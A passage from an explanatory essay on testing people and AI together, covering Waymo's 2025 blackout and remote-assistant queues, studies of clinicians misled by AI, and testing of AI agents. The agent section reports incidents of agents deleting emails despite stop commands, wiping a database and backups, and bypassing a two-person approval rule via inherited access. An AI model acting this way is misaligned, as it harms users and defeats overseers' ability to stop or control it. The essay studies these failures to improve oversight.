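| 1.0 | nearly 100% | 720 | about 7 minutes |
| 5.0 | 100% | 144 | about 55 minutes |

A manager who saw requests rise from 0.5 to 0.8 would notice almost no change on the streets. A further rise to 1.0 would leave 80 cars stopped. The collapse at 5.0 would be quick, with about 370 cars already waiting ten minutes after the surge began.

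Hiring more assistants helps less than one might expect. With 24 assistants, 288 cars would be moving, but each request would still take about 21 minutes. Keeping up would take more than 60 assistants, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. Answering in 30 seconds instead of a minute has the same effect as doubling the staff, but hurried assistants may give more wrong answers. The most effective remedy is to have the cars request help less often, though they then make more decisions that nobody checks.

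The order in which assistants answer requests also matters. If one robotaxi is stuck behind another, helping the rear car first wastes time. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith describes inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests as an industry-wide problem, and warns that they can make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

Simulating a single blackout tests only one level of demand. Testers can steadily raise the rate of simulated requests to find the point at which the assistants can no longer keep up. They should record how many answers are wrong as well as how long the cars wait. Testing the assistants one at a time, with no queue, would not show how rising demand affects errors and waiting times.

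### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's assistants were overloaded in this way on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and cars at dark traffic lights sent confirmation requests faster than the assistants could answer them.

Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services. It had 829 cars operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours, they had no notable trouble with dark traffic lights. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for help began to rise well above their usual level, and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

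Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area that day. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or first responders had to retrieve the rest. Waymo warned that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it is not a count of unanswered requests. The total also counts stops rather than cars, although SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

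The city's account is harsher. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. Stationary cars also held up public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. The city acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout, and thinks its records leave out many incidents because staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

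Dispatchers had trouble reaching anyone who could move the cars. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., they made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. One free operator would have spent about half of that period on these calls. According to SFCTA, Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars also slowed answers on the hotline. The hotline therefore failed for the same reason as the service it was meant to back up, and testing it on a quiet day would not have revealed this.

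There had been a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers had to call the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

Axios reported that outside experts at first suspected the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and the assistants. Smith suggested that the cars might instead have rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo might have managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo itself cited a backlog of requests, which points to a shortage of capacity as the main cause but doesn't show how well the company managed the queue.

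Philip Koopman, the engineer who compiled the timeline of the Cruise crash, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems. By Waymo's timeline, that would have been about 55 minutes earlier, a long time in a surge like the invented fleet's.

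Koopman is probably right that an earlier decision would have helped, but suspending the service doesn't clear the streets. Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Cars still had to find somewhere to park or drive back to a depot through the same dark junctions. A company should therefore rehearse a suspension with its whole fleet and time it until the last car is out of the way.

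Missy Cummings argued that the event was no exception, because California often loses power. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), she called for federal rules on remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman wanted companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets passed a certain size. Koopman also proposed mock disaster drills at Waymo's test sites, with city officials taking part.

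### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo told the commission that it had added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. The alert gives managers more time to respond, and the marking reduces the number of requests in the queue. Testers should check the marking separately to see what the cars do if the marked region is wrong or out of date, and whether they make more mistakes at dark junctions when people confirm fewer of their decisions.

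Staffing remains harder to judge. In February, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each request took a minute and all 70 people were free to answer, they could handle 1.4 requests per car per hour. But Waymo has not published how long requests take, and some of the 70 have other duties, such as coordinating with emergency services. At a city hearing on 2 March, the company apologised for the disruption but would not give the ratio of remote operators to cars or say when it would increase its capacity.

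California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for automated vehicles, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. It had published a first draft in August 2024, before the blackout, so the rules were not only a response to it. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that emergency officials can now order robotaxis out of an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. The department can also limit the size of a fleet or where it drives. Since 1 July, companies have had to answer an emergency line within 30 seconds and staff it with people who know the vehicle's situation.

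These limits are easy to test, but they cover only the start of a response. A company could answer in ten seconds and order its cars to leave within a minute while one of them still blocked a junction. A useful drill would place the call during a simulated surge and measure the time until the ambulance gets through.

The new reporting rule has a similar gap. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must report an immobilisation if a driverless car stops in an active lane, can't continue, and needs retrieval or a human driver. More than 96 percent of Waymo's long stops during the blackout would not have to be reported, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves. Yet a car that waits 40 minutes for an answer can delay an ambulance as badly as one that needs a tow truck. The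 utilities commission does collect data on stops of two minutes or more, but San Francisco said in February that Waymo's confidentiality claims kept the city from seeing where those stops happened and how long they lasted. The city asked for that data, and for emergency plans and exercises that scale with fleet size.

SB 1246, a California bill, took a more direct approach by requiring at least one remote assistant or driver for every three passenger vehicles, according to the Legislature's analysis. The invented fleet of 800 would need 267 people, who could easily handle five requests per car per hour. On a normal day, each would get about three requests every two hours. This staffing level would prevent the queue but might bring back the problem of people losing attention because they have so little to do. A rule that capped waiting time during a specified surge in requests would let companies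 comply by adding staff or making their cars ask for help less often.

Traffic jams have continued for other reasons. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reported that Waymo cars ran out of battery in gridlock after the 2026 Fourth of July fireworks and blocked streets for hours. A blackout map or a faster assistant cannot move a car with a flat battery. Waymo was better prepared for the storm that flooded streets on 18 November. It tracked the weather and reduced its fleet before it paused the service, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026).

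The day before the storm, the DMV had ordered Waymo off California's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the order concerned roadworks, not the blackout. Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the United States and recalled its cars for a software update. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that the recall also covered trouble at junctions where people direct traffic by hand. Police had directed traffic by hand during the blackout too, so a drill that only switched off the lights would omit part of what the cars and their assistants faced that evening.

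## How can people and AI be tested together?

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 92 percent. Testers could not have predicted the combined result from either the doctors' score or the model's score. GPT-4 is an old model by now, but testers still face this problem.

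The way designers divide the work also affects how well a person and an AI perform together. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield. A drone scanned the road ahead, and either a simulated person or an AI judged whether it was clear. In one version the person had to approve the AI's judgements, and in another the AI could overrule the person if it was much more confident. Changing only these arrangements changed the results significantly. The combined systems' performance also didn't fall neatly between that of the person alone and the AI alone. The simulated people followed simple rules, so the study shows how much the arrangement can matter but not what real people would do.

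### Joint Activity Testing

Researchers at Ohio State University developed Joint Activity Testing to measure how joint performance, the result that people and AI achieve together, changes as the work gets harder. The method builds on Woods's idea of graceful extensibility. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of several schools of research, explains that the school behind this method judges the team as a whole, regardless of how much of the work the machine does.

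Suppose a hospital wants to test its warning tool this way. The testers collect old cases with known outcomes and sort them from easy to hard. They have to define difficulty before they see any results, perhaps by how many of a patient's readings conflict, or else "hard" will just mean "the cases people got wrong". They then run the tool on every case and make sure the set includes some where it does well, some where it is mediocre and some where it is badly wrong, because a random sample would contain very few bad errors.

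Doctors then assess the cases, some with the tool and some without it. The testers plot the share of correct assessments against difficulty in a joint performance graph, with a separate line for each group. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* describes these graphs as a way to see how a team balances efficiency and accuracy as difficulty increases. Here are invented results for accuracy.

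| Difficulty | Doctors alone | Tool alone | Doctors with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

On average, the tool makes the doctors slightly better. At level 5, though, they get only 40 percent of cases right, and without the tool they would have got 70 percent, so the difficulty of the cases can't explain the drop. The hospital would have seen from the tool's own score that it was weak at that level. But the table shows that doctors often don't overrule it there, though a manager could reasonably have assumed they would, since they do well on those cases without it.

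One scale of difficulty may not be enough, because people and machines can struggle with different cases. If the tool made its worst errors on patients whom any doctor would recognise as ill, those errors would be scattered across the easy levels and might not stand out on the graph. Testers should also plot the results against how wrong the tool was.

### Nurses with good and bad predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods described a large test of this kind in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). About 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. A good result meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others.

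The researchers compared four configurations of an early warning tool:

- no AI assistance;
- a percentage showing how likely the patient was to need emergency attention;
- a display of the patient's vital signs with AI annotations highlighting relevant data;
- both the percentage and the annotations.

Participants did 53 to 67 percent better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading.

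A result can be more than 100 percent worse because the percentages measure the change in participants' concern relative to the gap between the ratings they gave emergencies and other patients when they had no AI. If they rated emergencies 7 on average and other patients 4, that gap would be three points. A misleading prediction that lowered their rating of an emergency by three points would then make them 100 percent worse, and the emergency would seem no more urgent than other patients. At 120 percent, the rating would fall to 3.4, below the average for other patients.

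The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses handled easily on their own, and its misleading predictions led them to rate emergencies as non-emergencies and non-emergencies as emergencies. Testing the nurses and the algorithm separately would have suggested that the nurses could catch what the algorithm missed. A hospital that relied on them to do so would have been wrong about the cases in which they seemed most dependable.

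Annotations point to the data behind a prediction so that a nurse can check it, but adding them to the predictions made no significant difference. Annotations alone had a similar effect to predictions, though a weaker one, helping when the AI was right and doing harm when it was wrong. The most likely reason is that they came from the same AI. If an algorithm misses a slow rise in a patient's heart rate, it will probably highlight something else, and a nurse who follows the highlighting will look away from the useful evidence. Further analysis suggested that participants couldn't reliably recognise which predictions were right. The researchers saw no sign that laziness or a conscious decision to leave the work to the AI explained the results. They concluded that the AI had changed how people thought about the patients, which is more specific than the automation bias of someone who doesn't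 bother to check.

According to a summary in Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), the researchers concluded from the study that tests must at least evaluate people and AI together and cover the full range of AI performance, from strong to weak. Both requirements seem well supported.

The study isn't enough for a hospital to decide whether to buy the tool, because that depends on how often the tool's predictions mislead. If every prediction were either very good, with a gain of 60 percent, or very misleading, with a loss of 108 percent, the tool would improve average performance as long as fewer than about 36 percent were misleading. This calculation assumes that extra concern about one patient makes up for a missed emergency in another, which few doctors would accept. But it shows how a tool could pass a test of average performance while misleading nurses about a third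 of the time.

Participants also couldn't examine the patient, ask a colleague or come back in an hour, as a nurse on a ward would. A nurse might underrate a patient at midnight and notice the mistake at one o'clock, but a single rating of an old case can't capture that correction.

### Loss and recovery

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes a method that follows people over time. The Resilience Stress Test lets people get used to an AI, makes the AI worse, and measures how much of their earlier performance survives. If *q*₀ is performance before the change and *q* is performance in a later block of trials, then *p* = *q* ÷ *q*₀ is the share that remains. The two main measures are

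deepest degradation = 1 − (lowest *p*)

retained function = 1 − average of (1 − *p*).

If people do better than before, so that *p* is above 1, the formulas count the loss as zero.

Liu applied them to data from an earlier chess experiment. In each of 30 trials, players chose a move, saw the AI's advice and then made a final choice. For one group, the AI's accuracy fell from 80 percent to 20 percent after the twentieth trial.

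| Trials | AI's accuracy | Share of good final moves | *p* | Loss (1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 20 | 80% | 0.696 | 1 | 0 |
| 21 to 25 | 20% | 0.208 | 0.299 | 0.701 |
| 26 to 30 | 20% | 0.328 | 0.471 | 0.529 |

The deepest degradation is 0.701. The average of the two losses is 0.615, so retained function is 0.385. If the players had stayed at 0.208 to the end, the deepest degradation would have been the same, but retained function would have dropped to 0.299. Liu uses both measures because a brief dip and a lasting collapse can have the same lowest point.

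The score of 0.208 is about what the players would have got by copying the AI every time. Their first choices, made before they saw any advice, did not get similarly worse, so the positions had not simply become harder. The players partly adapted in the last five trials. But of the 48 who had started well enough for Liu to calculate individual scores, only four (8.3 percent) got back to at least 90 percent of their own baseline. The rest may have needed more than ten trials with the bad AI to recover.

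Retained function depends heavily on the baseline. Using all of the first 20 trials as Liu's baseline, instead of trials 11 to 20, raises it to 0.443, but only because the players did worse in the first ten trials, which lowers the baseline. Two testers who choose different baselines could therefore give the same system different scores, so Liu asks testers to report the baseline, the task, the change in the AI and the length of the observation period with the result.

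The chess baseline also included good advice, so the score mixes the loss of useful help with the harm from following bad advice. Suppose a player can find a good move alone half the time. If that player ignored the AI after it got worse, their retained function would be 0.5 ÷ 0.696, or about 0.72. The fall from 1 to 0.72 is lost help, which no player could have avoided, and any further fall is harm from bad advice. A tester who wants to know how well supervisors resist a failing AI should report the two separately.

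Recovery probably depends on whether people find out that they were wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people talked with an AI adviser over repeated trials. Participants relied more on good advice than on bad advice only when the researchers told them the right answers. Without those answers, an adviser that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. A test that reveals the answer after each case could therefore show a recovery that would not happen in a hospital where diagnoses take months to confirm.

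### Rejecting the advice

For AI that makes occasional errors rather than getting permanently worse, Liu compares people's answers before and after they see wrong advice. In a study of judgements about art, 244 non-experts were right 51.2 percent of the time before seeing wrong advice and 34.0 percent afterwards. In a study of 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology, accuracy fell from 51.0 to 43.9 percent.

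The dermatology group was more resilient to the AI's mistakes. When these participants had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 85 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent in the art study. But when they had been wrong and the AI was right, they accepted the correction only 10 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent in the art study. A group can therefore resist bad advice largely because it resists advice in general. The figures don't prove that experts are more stubborn, because the two studies used different tasks.

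The art study shows the same trade-off between individuals. People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse on the 19 cases, out of 24, in which it was right. Someone who can get half of such a set right alone would score 12 by rejecting all the AI's advice and 19 by accepting all of it, but accepting all of it guarantees a wrong answer in the five cases where the AI fails. If one of those five errors could kill someone, 12 might be the better score, but then the right decision is not to use the AI, because a supervisor who always rejects its advice gets no benefit from it and still spends time reading it.

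Teaching people to judge their own performance more accurately may not help them reject wrong advice from an AI. In a study of logical reasoning with 249 participants, some took a tutorial designed to teach this skill. Among those who had misjudged themselves at first, the average error in self-assessment fell from 1.67 to 1.14. But Liu found no improvement in their answers when the AI's advice was wrong. The estimated effect was −0.014 (95 percent confidence interval −0.089 to 0.060), so a small benefit is still possible. A person can know that they get about six questions in ten right without knowing which six, so they may still follow wrong advice. Similarly, a well-calibrated model may be unable to pick out its own errors.

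Testing supervisors only on their final answers can make a difficult task look like vulnerability to bad advice. In Liu's trip-planning study, accuracy under misleading advice ranged from 20.9 to 72.1 percent across six versions of the task, and was lower for complex trips. Most of this variation came from the difficulty of the task, since accuracy before people saw the advice had varied in much the same way. On average, the bad advice lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

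Liu had already inspected all these datasets while developing the measures, so the method still needs a test planned in advance on new data. The method also requires people to answer before they see the AI's output, whereas many real tools show their output first. A doctor who has already written down a diagnosis may defend it more firmly than one who hasn't. Comparing separate groups with and without AI, as Joint Activity Testing can, avoids this problem but requires more participants.

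### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from a trial in Sweden's mammography screening programme. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, an AI scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images from higher-risk examinations.

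The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support (about 82 cases) and 1.76 without it (about 93 cases). The ratio was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI support as no worse if they could show that it raised the rate by no more than 20 percent, and it narrowly met that standard. The result doesn't establish that AI support reduced interval cancers.

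Other outcomes were clearer. Screening found 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and in both groups 98.5 percent of women without cancer got a correct all-clear. AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, according to Sánchez. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, concluded that radiologists with AI support can "safely and efficiently" find more cancers, as Allegretto reported in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

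For a screening programme deciding whether to adopt this AI, the trial is much better evidence than a study of students reading old charts, however large, because it included real patients, working radiologists and the actual frequency of AI errors. Sánchez similarly classes the benefit in detection tasks as demonstrated, but the harm from wrong advice as a signal from single or limited studies.

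But we can learn very little from the published outcomes about what happened when the AI was wrong. Suppose AI support prevented 20 interval cancers but caused nine others, because the AI gave low scores to scans with visible tumours and the single reader assigned to each scan missed them. The totals with and without AI would differ by 11, the same as if the AI had prevented 11 and caused none.

An interval cancer in the AI group isn't necessarily an AI error. The AI may have flagged the tumour and the radiologists dismissed it, or the tumour may not have been visible yet. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* ran the version used in the Swedish trial on past examinations from Norway and found that 45.0 percent of interval cancers had received the top score, meaning the AI had correctly raised suspicion. *Missed and true interval cancers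 on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 interval cancers, 19 of which had received low scores from an AI. When radiologists reviewed the images, they classed 12 of those 19 as true negatives, meaning there had been nothing to find. The AI may have overlooked a sign of cancer in the other seven.

Researchers could do something similar with the Swedish data by running the AI on the control group's images, finding the cancers to which it gives low scores, and counting how many of them two unaided radiologists caught. Because the women were assigned at random, the AI group should contain about as many such cancers. If a single radiologist who saw the AI's low score caught far fewer of them, this would reveal a hidden harm from the AI's mistakes. If the numbers were similar, the radiologists, unlike the nurses, would have passed the test.

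Trials like this are also slow. Recruitment began in April 2021 and the main result appeared in January 2026. The Norwegian study has already examined a newer version of the AI, which gives its top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening detects, up from 87.1 percent. The newer version is probably better, but the trial did not test how radiologists respond to it.

### Is it worth the cost?

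Joint tests are slower and more expensive than running a model on stored data, as Morey, Rayo and Woods admit in their AI Frontiers essay. Testers have to recruit professionals, choose cases and analyse the results, and they may have to repeat the test after an update. The method's inventors are developing software and a guide to make this easier. Until these are ready, a small company with a low-risk product could fairly object that a full test would cost more than it was worth.

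The objection is weaker for a hospital or an aircraft, and testers can reduce the cost by choosing on paper which interactions to test. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes doing this at the design stage. Analysts draw a diagram of what the person and the AI each do, and mark every point where one gives information to the other. For each point, they go through a general list of possible failures, such as a small change in input completely changing the AI's output. They make each failure specific to the system, then trace its possible causes and effects.

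One example is an imaginary AI that helps air traffic controllers fit an unplanned landing into the queue. The AI could fail by repeatedly changing the sequence it recommends, or by recommending one that the controller can't understand in time. After a few such recommendations, the controller might stop looking at them or accept them without understanding them. This analysis doesn't require a working AI, and it gives testers specific situations to try with real controllers. Testers can't use it to estimate how likely a controller is to respond in either way.

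Simulation can help at the same stage. In *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination*, IJtsma and Hargis (2026) model how much effort people and robots must put into coordinating as a mission unfolds, using disaster response as a case study. Their tool helps designers discard a bad division of work before building it, but IJtsma and Hargis say it is not for verification or validation.

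A hospital also pays some of the cost only once. After it has built a set of cases with known outcomes and scores from people working without the tool, it can reuse them when the tool changes, as long as it recruits new participants. It could start with the cases where the new version's output differs most from the old version's.

### Students and artificial cases

The results from nursing students may not apply to licensed nurses, and the study's dozen licensed nurses were too few to settle how much experience matters. Morey, Rayo and Woods respond that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. In the dermatology results, too, long experience did not prevent a loss. Sánchez also describes a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians even after training in AI literacy. So it would be unwise to assume that professionals are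 immune. The size of the effect could still be quite different for them, and a hospital shouldn't apply the students' percentages to its staff. A sensible compromise is to use students to find the cases that cause trouble, then give those cases to a smaller group of experienced nurses.

Artificial cases are a more serious problem, because they can change the direction of a result. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a study in which radiologists read 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer. This was quicker than finding 379 cancers through screening, which would mean screening about 59,000 women at the Swedish trial's detection rate of 6.4 cancers per 1,000. The high share of cancers made the radiologists far more suspicious than in routine screening. Without AI, they found 81 percent of the cancers, compared with 61 percent in the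 original routine readings, but they also raised false alarms about 124 of the 379 healthy women, compared with six in the original readings.

AI support then lowered the share of cancers they found to 75 percent. With it, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had previously missed, while false alarms fell to 53. The developers had calibrated the AI to perform like radiologists in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so its advice probably made the radiologists more reluctant to raise an alarm, closer to how they usually are. Taken alone, this study would suggest that AI makes radiologists miss cancers, the opposite of what the Swedish trial alone would suggest.

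A test with many planted errors shows well how people fail, but it gives a poor estimate of how often they will. To estimate that, testers need a realistic mix of cases, perhaps with a few planted failures among a doctor's normal work. They also need to test in the real workplace. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes an AI for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons that researchers discovered only by going there.

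### Beyond the cases tested

Morey and Rayo say in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that they designed the method to help testers anticipate how a system will respond to scenarios they haven't tried. The shape of the graph is meant to show where performance is heading, but it can mislead testers about those scenarios. In the invented hospital results, a straight line through the first three levels predicts that doctors with the tool will score about 0.86 at level 5, but they score 0.40.

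Testers of a medical AI can plant badly wrong predictions for ordinary patients and see whether doctors follow them. The result should carry over to other situations that produce similar-looking mistakes, even situations nobody has foreseen. It won't carry over to mistakes that look different, and it doesn't show how often either kind will occur. In 2022 the National Academies still saw a need for methods to test human-AI teams at or beyond the limits of the AI's competence, and judged existing methods promising but unproven.

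Morey, Rayo and Woods expect every test to miss some vulnerabilities. They warn against simply patching the ones a test reveals, because a patch can introduce new vulnerabilities. They would rather use the results to help professionals recognise and recover from failures that no test covered.

Results can also go out of date while the AI stays the same. In colonoscopy, one study found that doctors working without AI detected precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of examinations before their clinics adopted it and in 22.4 percent after they had used it routinely. As Sánchez points out, this was a simple before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the decline. But if skills do fade, a hospital that measured its doctors' unaided performance only once, before it introduced the tool, would overestimate how well they could manage without it. It would have to repeat the unaided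 half of the test every year or so.

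## What changes when the AI is an agent that plans and uses tools?

A tester can check a classifier one scan at a time by comparing its label for each scan with the right answer. An agent is harder to test because it acts in a series of steps, and the result of each step affects the next. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its mistakes are unrelated, it will complete a 50-step task without a mistake only about 61 percent of the time. A tester who looks only at the final result may also miss harm done along the way, such as when an agent tidies a database correctly but emails every customer twice.

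An agent also chooses some of its own inputs, and its memory can change how it behaves without any software update. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both problems with an imaginary agent that tracks what is around a naval task group. The agent combines reports from radar, aircraft, submarines and allies, and chooses which of them to query next to fill gaps. Suppose testers want to know whether it does worse in bad weather. It may also query different sources in bad weather, so they can't easily tell whether the weather or the choice of sources caused a poor result.

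The agent carries its picture of the situation from one watch to the next, and passes on both observations and its own inferences without marking which is which. If it guessed on Monday that a distant contact was a fishing boat, Thursday's officer may see "fishing boat" without knowing that nobody saw one. The agent's own decisions on Thursday also depend on that guess, which didn't exist when testers approved the system. Nothing prompts a new test, because the version number hasn't changed. Wiping the memory would restore the system they tested, but officers want the agent because it remembers earlier watches.

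### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly by American, British and NATO bodies. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie these practices, and sorted the assumptions into four groups.

| Group | What testers assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Behaviour falls into classes, so a few cases can stand for the rest | It puts together new actions as it works |
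| Specifiability | Testers know the inputs in advance | It decides what to look up |
| Specifiability | The tools and systems it connects to stay the same | It can gain tools and helpers after approval |
| Stability | Repeated runs vary around a stable pattern | Small early differences grow along the chain |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes its behaviour |
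| Stability | The goal stays fixed | It reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents send each other free-form text that no specification covers |
| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and step in in time | It is harder to predict, works faster and delegates tasks out of sight |

The failure of the first assumption is easy to miss. Deleting a duplicate record and deleting a customer's only record are the same command, so a tester who treats deletions as one class and samples a few may never see the dangerous kind. Composability fails when plans that are sound individually don't fit together. In another of the paper's scenarios, separate agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Their plans can assume different timetables, and the fault appears only when someone combines them.

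Richard and colleagues identify supervisability as a gap but don't assess it, although it is the most important of the eight for a system that depends on its supervisor. Assessing it would require experiments with people, which their collection of practices doesn't cover. It would also require a stable measure of the agent's performance, because nobody can tell whether an officer relies on an agent too much without knowing how good the agent is.

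The rest of the argument is an inference from the properties of agents. Richard and colleagues ran no operational tests, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may already have closed some of the gaps. Their table of assumptions is therefore best used as a checklist for a particular agent. Most of the assumptions would still hold for an agent with three fixed tools and no memory between tasks.

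### Ten narrower claims

An assurance case is a structured argument that links claims about a system to evidence. Richard and colleagues conclude that the published methods can't support a broad claim about how an agent will behave in use. They propose ten narrower claims that the methods might support once they mature.

- On specifiability, people rely on the agent only in a defined role and setting. Testers can recognise a bad plan even when the final answer looks fine. Software checks the most consequential actions against written rules before they happen.
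- On stability, testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation between runs. They can trace the change to its cause and judge whether it was justified. Corrections reach every place where the agent uses the old information, and do so in time.
- On composability, testers have measured how a team of agents differs from its members. They can observe what the agents send each other. They can trace a failure to its origin and follow its spread. They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the team.

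There are no claims about supervisability, for the reasons above.

For the naval agent, testers could first run one scenario many times with the same memory to learn how much its picture of the situation normally varies. They could then keep a frozen copy of the approved agent and occasionally feed it the same live reports that the working agent receives. If the copy classifies a contact as unknown and the working agent classifies it as a fishing boat, the difference probably comes from memory. Someone still has to find out which is right, since the working agent may have learned something true.

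Other methods are weaker. Testers often use a second language model to grade long chains of steps. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's stated reasoning, but none of its actions, raised the grader's false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. They recommend such graders for sorting cases, not for certification. Measuring teams of agents is also difficult. They cite a finding that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between runs.

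### Pausing and stopping

For an agent, failing gracefully could mean pausing before a harmful step, asking for help, undoing what it has done, or handing over a usable account of its work. An agent can do one of these and fail at another, so each needs its own test.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents with AI systems, from chatbots to coding agents, into 12 kinds of failure. In one incident, a director at Meta saw an agent called OpenClaw start deleting her emails in bulk. She understood what was going wrong and repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but they didn't work, and the agent carried on until she reached her computer and ended the process. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. In another case, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds, too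 fast for anyone to respond.

Wang and colleagues count 60 incidents in which people could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it. In 54 of them, the system was highly autonomous, meaning it took the lead while people delegated, approved or watched. The counts reflect what journalists and others chose to report, so they don't show how common such failures are. But all 12 kinds of failure occurred at both low and high autonomy, which suggests that reducing an agent's autonomy changes how it fails but doesn't rule out any kind of failure.

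A pause is fairly easy to test. Testers can set an agent to delete files in a copy of the real system, press stop on the device the supervisor would have available, and count the files it deletes afterwards. If it deletes five files a second and takes ten seconds to stop, the supervisor loses 50 files even after reacting instantly. Testers should also press stop when the agent is halfway through a step, and check that it finishes or undoes that step.

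An approval step can fail even if the agent always reaches it. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to its live systems, but its Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass that rule. It then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A test with a junior employee's account wouldn't have revealed the bypass. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the model and task the same, varying the permissions, and asking each time what the user could have seen, stopped and undone. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31. With permission only to search, the same model could only have listed prices.

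Supervisors who stop an agent at every error will often interrupt it unnecessarily. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that, without outside help, agents corrected 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8 percent) in desktop computer tasks and 66 of 201 (32.8 percent) in web tasks, usually within two steps. Waiting two steps is sensible while an agent edits a draft, but the agent that deleted the database did so in one step. Testers should therefore report recovery separately for reversible and irreversible errors.

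### Asking for help

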